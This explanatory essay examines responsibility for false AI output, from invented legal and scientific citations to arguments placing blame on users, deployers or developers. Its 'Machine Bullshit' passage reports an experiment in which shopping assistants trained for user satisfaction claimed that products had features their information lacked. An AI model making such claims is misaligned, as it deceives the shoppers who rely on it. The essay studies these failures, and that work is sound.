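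Growth in use and detection therefore probably explains much of the increase up to 2025. The recent fall is harder to interpret. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and found that the share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models of 2026 may do better. Heavier penalties could also have made lawyers more careful, or judges could be missing subtler errors. For American lawyers, there were already 361 entries for 2026 by mid-October, well above the total for 2025.

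As models improve, fines give lawyers less reason to check citations. Suppose a half-hour check of 30 citations costs a lawyer $150 in time, and the fine for an invented case is $3,000. If 6.57% of citations are invented, independently of one another, the brief has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The check is worth its cost if the chance of getting caught is more than about 6%. If only one citation in 1,000 is invented, the brief has a 3% chance of containing at least one, and the expected fine is less than $90 even if the court catches every invented case. The fine alone would then not justify the check, though the harm to the client's case and the lawyer's reputation still might.

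To find out whether lawyers are becoming more careful, researchers would need to know what share of the AI-assisted filings that cite authorities in a given period contain invented citations, including those nobody has noticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates one documented case of AI hallucination for about every 41,000 of the 40 million American cases filed since January 2023. But most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and the count of hallucinations includes only the errors that courts wrote about.

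Counting AI-assisted filings is difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings. Researchers could avoid this problem by looking up every citation in a random sample of all filings from each quarter. They could then compare the share of filings that cite an invented case with the share in a sample from before ChatGPT. This comparison wouldn't separate the effect of carelessness from that of wider AI use, but it wouldn't depend on what judges happen to notice.

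### Judges' own errors

Judges sign their work too, and a judge's mistake has immediate legal force. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors such as false quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, they said an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, on the other. Both rulings had gone out before the usual review. That review might have caught the errors, and staff at each court had access to the databases they needed, but nothing stopped a draft from being released before it was reviewed.

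Judges can also sign orders that contain false citations, as when the trial court in a Georgia divorce case adopted an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that cited nonexistent cases. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, told Ars Technica that he expects more such cases because judges with heavy caseloads rely on lawyers to draft orders for them (*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). A party who can't afford an appeal may have to accept the ruling. The opposing party can't ask for the judge to be fined, so the remedy is usually to withdraw or overturn the ruling.

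### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11, so what they owe for a faulty report depends mainly on the contract and what the client demands. In 2025, under a government contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues. The review also cited other nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

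Deloitte issued a corrected version of the review in October that disclosed the firm's use of an OpenAI model. The firm also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

A one-minute search of a library catalogue would have shown that the book was invented, and the judgment was public, so it could have been checked too. Deloitte has not explained publicly why nobody looked. The department also missed the errors before publishing the report, though it had paid a firm of experts partly to avoid redoing the research. A partial refund lowers the price of the report but doesn't compensate anyone who relied on it. It also gives firms little incentive to check if clients seldom discover such errors.

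### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientists can check a reference in their own paper by searching for its title or its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have. The search is free and usually takes less than a minute. Reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, concentrate on the methods and results and seldom look up all the references. Co-authors may each assume that another has checked them.

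GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned the roughly 4,800 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, all of which had passed peer review. This rate of about 1% is closer to a true rate than anything available for the courts, because GPTZero scanned every accepted paper and not only those that had got someone into trouble. It doesn't show how common the problem is among authors who used AI. NeurIPS replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true of a background reference, but less so if the paper's argument depends on it.

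Publishers told Nature that they are seeing more invented references in submissions. A 2026 preprint on nonexistent citations by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, quoted in Mind Matters, warns that hallucinations are "steadily infiltrating knowledge production at scale".

The rules for researchers resemble those for lawyers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds authors responsible for any material they produce with AI and asks them to disclose their use of AI. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, treats invented references as a breach of its ethics code and rejects papers containing them before review. arXiv, the public archive where many researchers post papers before peer review, holds every author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science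 section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

A year's ban could harm a researcher whose career depends on posting results quickly far more than a $3,000 fine would harm most lawyers. Conferences and publishers can also check more consistently than courts, because every paper passes through their submission systems. Software could compare each reference with public indexes before a reviewer sees the paper. A person would still have to look at the mismatches, because a reference that the software can't find may be a real paper with a typing error. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature that misspelt names and wrong years or DOIs were already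 common in citations before generative AI.

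## Arguments over who should answer for a false output

A lawyer or scientist who signs a text accepts responsibility for it, but most people who act on a chatbot's answer sign nothing. Who should be responsible for a mistake then depends partly on what kind of thing the answer is. It comes from a machine, like a thermometer reading, but it is also made of sentences, and people normally hold whoever tells them something responsible for getting it right.

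### Instrument readings and testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell each other, in court or elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that it has proved difficult to specify how people learn from a speaker's say-so. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a witness's reliability justifies believing the witness in a similar way to how a thermometer's reliability justifies believing the thermometer. If he is right, the reader of a chatbot's answer should mainly ask how often the chatbot is correct on this sort of question.

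One objection is that some attitudes make sense towards people but not towards instruments. If a friend tells you the wrong time for a train, you can resent it and expect an apology, but you can't reasonably do either with a stopped clock. Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, defends a related difference by counting a speaker, but not a clock, as part of the process that produces the resulting belief. In other work, he adds that using an instrument can still mean depending on other people, because social practices and expectations support its use. For example, a nurse trusts the ward's thermometer partly because someone at the hospital is supposed to test it.

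The two models imply different duties. An instrument's maker has to state its limits, and its users have to know them. Speakers vouch for each thing they say, and a general caveat doesn't release them. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, imagines a friend who confidently gives wrong directions to a restaurant, adding, "I'm only human, and none of us are perfect." Boyd thinks the friend still owes an apology. If the friend had given a more specific warning, such as that he always confuses two streets near the restaurant, anyone who got lost there would have less to complain about.

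Calling a chatbot an instrument doesn't put all the responsibility on the user, because the maker of a faulty thermometer also has to answer for it. Language models are also hard to use as instruments because their errors have no fixed limit. A kitchen scale may be accurate to one gram, while a model's wrong date can be off by a day or a century. The user would need an error rate for the question at hand, and developers rarely supply one.

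### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

On the testimony model, someone has to vouch for what is said. A common argument that the chatbot can't do this is that asserting something requires beliefs and intentions, which a language model may not have. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that we could call the output "quasi-assertion" and still learn from it in the same way. It discusses an airport loudspeaker announcement, from which passengers can learn their gate whether a human employee or a computer makes it.

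The airport example works less well for responsibility. Passengers who miss a flight because of a wrong announcement will blame the airport in both cases, since its staff choose the gate and the computer only reads it out. ChatGPT differs because nobody at OpenAI decides what it will tell a particular user.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both the view that chatbots assert things as someone else's proxy and the view that talk of chatbots asserting things is a useful fiction. After considering how the ability to assert develops, they propose "proto-assertion", an early form of assertion. The comparison with development suggests that a speaker can produce something close to an assertion before being able to answer for it. Parents, for example, answer for what a small child tells the neighbours.

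*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) concludes that a model trained on text "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model reproduces the form of people's statements without taking responsibility for its output. The paper also discusses the view that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, in which a sentence can be correct in the game and false about the world. But a person who asks about a drug dose needs an answer that is true about the world. If the model can't vouch for its output, the company that presents it as an answer must either vouch for it or make clear that nobody does.

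### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so can't intend to convey the truth, or has intentions that come from its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text. The argument applies to true outputs as well, because the same process produces them. They also object to the word "hallucination", partly because it lets developers blame the model.

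In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that Frankfurt's concept requires an ulterior motive. Actors rehearsing a play don't care whether their lines are true, but they aren't bullshitting. He also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north by responding to the Earth's magnetic field. The most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", for example, also makes the sentence true.

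The compass is a good counterexample to the argument from intentions, because it has no intentions and sailors rely on it anyway. A lack of concern for truth therefore doesn't by itself make a source unreliable. But sailors can look up the difference between magnetic and geographic north for their location and correct for it, while people who use chatbots have no similar table of corrections.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made indifference measurable by comparing a model's claims with its internal estimates. For each statement, they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to its being true when asked a multiple-choice question, and whether the model then claimed it was true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their index is

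$$\text{BI} = 1-|r(p,y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the estimates. A model that always claimed the opposite of its estimate would score near 0, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent to truth.

They also tested shopping assistants built on two small open models. A shopper wanted a certain feature, which the assistant's information listed as present, listed as absent or did not mention. Before extra training, one model claimed the cheapest product had the feature 20.9% of the time when the information did not mention it and 11.8% of the time when it was listed as absent. After training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, the figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's internal estimates changed much less than its claims.

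These were older models trained with a narrow reward, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the experiment counts against the idea that all language models are by nature equally indifferent to truth. How closely a model's claims match its estimates depends on what developers reward, so developers are partly responsible for it.

### The case for the user

Users decide what to do with an answer, and often only they know what is at stake. A developer can't tell whether a question about the strength of a beam comes from a student or from someone about to remove a wall. Users also influence the answer by how they phrase the request. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, point out that a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" a conclusion isn't seeking information, and that telling a model to act as a cardiologist doesn't give it a cardiologist's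 expertise. Users who ask for only one side of an issue help cause the one-sided answers they get.

Another argument is that making developers pay for every loss would be unfair, because a subscriber who staked their savings on an unchecked answer would pass the cost to the other subscribers. Users who know they will bear their own losses have a reason to check answers, and they can still risk their own money if they want to.

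But a user who can decide whether to act on an answer may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Germani and Spitale recommend that users supply the relevant knowledge or have the system retrieve it from sources. They accept that people who lack expertise may not notice when these safeguards fail, and write that for such users more of the burden falls on transparent sources, verification and the design of the system. The argument for holding the user responsible is therefore strongest for professionals working in their own field.

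### The case for the deployer

The deployer chooses where people use the model and what they can do there. An airline that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot saves money only if customers act on the answers without calling to confirm them. That same reliance harms customers when an answer is false, so it seems unfair for the airline to keep the savings and leave customers with the losses. A deployer can also read thousands of conversations and notice a recurring mistake, while each customer sees only their own.

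The main difficulty with holding deployers responsible is that many can't inspect or change the model they use. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability, that developers alter models after release, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A small clinic can't retrain a model and may have no power to negotiate its contract. But it can still decide not to use the model for dosing, and a deployer that can't test a system for a dangerous task has a good reason not to use it for that task.

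### The case for the developer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In later work he asked who is best placed to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm and act on the result.

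One principle assigns responsibility to whoever can catch or correct an error with the least effort. For mistakes that many users encounter, this is often the developer, just as one tutor can check a handout with less effort than 300 students can. In other cases it is the business that deploys the model or the person using it. A pharmacy that puts a chatbot on its website can correct its own opening hours more easily than the company that trained the model, and a programmer can run a test in seconds.

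The three Oxford researchers who proposed using models as translators also want developers to have a legal duty. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", by which they mean subtle errors, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. They argue that these gradually damage science, education and public debate, even if no single answer does measurable harm.

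"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) finds that EU law has few duties to tell the truth, and that these mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public institutions. A medical chatbot draws on general sources like a health website but gives personal advice like a doctor, so it falls between two things the law already regulates to some extent. The paper therefore proposes that providers of both general and specialised models should have a duty to minimise careless speech.

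The article's proposal would require providers to align their models with reliable knowledge, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do this and involve the public in disputed topics. Despite the article's title, the proposal would not make every false statement unlawful, and no single company or authority would decide what is true. The University of Oxford (2024) lists practical measures such as disclosing training data and building fact checks and confidence scores into the output.

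Wachter and colleagues find some legal support in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" next to a businessman's name, and the court held that this infringed his rights, although the suggestions came from other people's searches. But Google had to act only after someone reported the problem, and Wachter and colleagues accept that the ruling doesn't imply a duty to ensure accuracy in advance.

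The proposal is also vague about how much careless speech is too much. A regulator could check whether a company published a report on its sources, but would need an agreed test to decide whether its model's answers were accurate enough. Drawing on varied sources suits questions about disputed history better than questions about drug doses, where the aim is to find the correct figure.

### Three ways to put responsibility in the wrong place

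In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are usually responsible for a machine only if they can control it or foresee what it will do. He argued that the manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, so it can be unfair to blame them. Language models seem to fit this description, since nobody chooses or predicts their individual sentences.

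A company can foresee a type of error without foreseeing the exact sentence, so the gap in responsibility is narrower than it looks. If one in 500 dosage answers was wrong in testing, the company can expect about 2,000 wrong answers in a million. The law can also make a company compensate an injured person even if the company did nothing blameworthy, just as an insurer pays for a fire it didn't start.

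The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite problem, in which a person who had little control gets the blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a control panel light had misled them about a valve. An official with eight seconds to approve a benefits decision is in a similar position. Most of the lawyers who filed invented cases were not in that position, because they could have looked the cases up.

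Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a third problem, "agency laundering", in which someone hides their responsibility for an outcome by attributing it to a machine. For example, a manager launders agency by setting a system to reject more claims and then telling applicants that "the algorithm decided". This differs from a responsibility gap, where supposedly nobody is responsible, because somebody is responsible but the technology makes them harder to identify.

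Boyd describes something similar in technology companies' legal arguments, concluding that companies treat chatbots as speakers or as conduits, whichever suits them. Google argued in Munich that its AI only passed on what other people had written, while Character Technologies, sued over a teenager's suicide, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. These were different companies with different products, so the comparison doesn't show that either contradicted itself. But the criticism would be fair if the same company claimed a speaker's rights for its chatbot in one case and denied a speaker's responsibilities in another.

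### The costs of shared and strict responsibility

Each party controls something, which is a reason to share responsibility. Germani and Spitale spread it across users, developers, institutions and societies. The risk is that each party then expects another to act. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that organisations using language models "routinely lack a named accountable actor", and that the studies they reviewed often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews what, on what evidence and with what power to overrule.

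Users are also unsure who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot answers. Participants blamed companies, the model or users, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear. This uncertainty leaves users without a clear place to complain.

Sharing responsibility works better if each party has a separate task. A developer could answer for the error rates it publishes, a hospital for testing the system on its own wards, and a clinician for comparing a dose with the prescription. If a patient is harmed, each can then show whether it did its part. The patient shouldn't have to work out each party's share before receiving any compensation.

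Placing strict responsibility on one party is simpler, but it could drive useful tools off the market. Suppose a company's free chatbot earns one cent per answer from advertising, each answer saves its user a dollar's worth of time, and one answer in 100,000 causes $10,000 of harm. Over 100,000 answers, users gain $100,000 and the company earns $1,000. If the company has to pay for the harm, it loses $9,000 and will probably withdraw the chatbot, although the benefits are ten times the harm. It could instead cover the harm by charging 10 cents per answer, which users should be willing to pay. Strict responsibility therefore most threatens free services and people who can't afford paid ones.

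A company could also keep the service and make the model refuse more questions. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce text of any length, no program can block every false statement about arithmetic and let every true one through. A filter that blocks all the false ones must also block infinitely many true ones. The proof doesn't show how often a filter will err, and perfect filtering remains possible in some cases, such as when outputs have a limited length. But it is a good reason to write legal duties as tolerated error rates for a stated use instead of requiring that a model never be wrong. Amer and colleagues add that refusals can also do harm, because the blocked text may include a warning that someone needs.

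### A false drug dose on a ward and at home

Doctors prescribe low-dose methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis to be taken once a week, and patients have died after taking it daily by mistake. Suppose someone asks a language model how often a patient should take a 10 mg dose, and the model outputs "once a day". A patient who followed that answer would take 70 mg a week instead of 10 mg.

A nurse on a hospital ward gets this answer from an assistant that the hospital built on a developer's model. The nurse has the prescription, can open the hospital's drug reference or call a pharmacist, and knows that a wrong dose can kill. The case for holding the user responsible is strongest under these conditions. A nurse who had time to check and didn't would share the blame, especially since the patient had no say.

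The hospital's share depends on how it set up the work. If it removed the drug reference from the ward's computers and left the nurse a minute per patient, blaming the nurse would make the nurse a moral crumple zone. Under Calabresi's principle, the hospital would also be responsible for most of the prevention. If nurses ask 50,000 dosing questions a year, spending a minute checking each answer would take them 833 hours. Pharmacists might need 200 hours to connect the assistant to the approved drug reference and test it. Nurses could then spend another 17 hours checking only the 1,000 answers about the most dangerous drugs, including methotrexate. The developer would still have to answer for any accuracy figures it gave the hospital.

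A patient at home whose label says only "take as directed" asks a general chatbot the same question. Once a day is a common schedule for tablets, so nothing about the answer looks wrong. The patient could quickly call a pharmacist for free, but has no particular reason to. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't identify this answer as dangerous.

The argument that only users know the stakes is weak here, because the stakes are clear from the question. If one company both trained the model and runs the chatbot, it is also the cheapest cost avoider for errors like this. It could list drugs with dangerous dosing mistakes, test the model on them before each release, and have it answer from the official leaflet. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would encourage such measures, although they had slower and less visible harms in mind. The company should bear most of the responsibility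 in this case, even if its terms of service tell users not to rely on medical answers.

Refusing all questions about doses would be a poor way to meet that responsibility. A patient who has taken methotrexate three days in a row and asks whether this is right needs to hear that it isn't and that they should get medical help immediately. For the original question, the chatbot could give the interval from the leaflet and tell the patient to confirm it with a pharmacist before taking the next tablet. A patient who ignored that instruction would bear more of the responsibility, because the chatbot would have told them which fact to check, with whom and by when.
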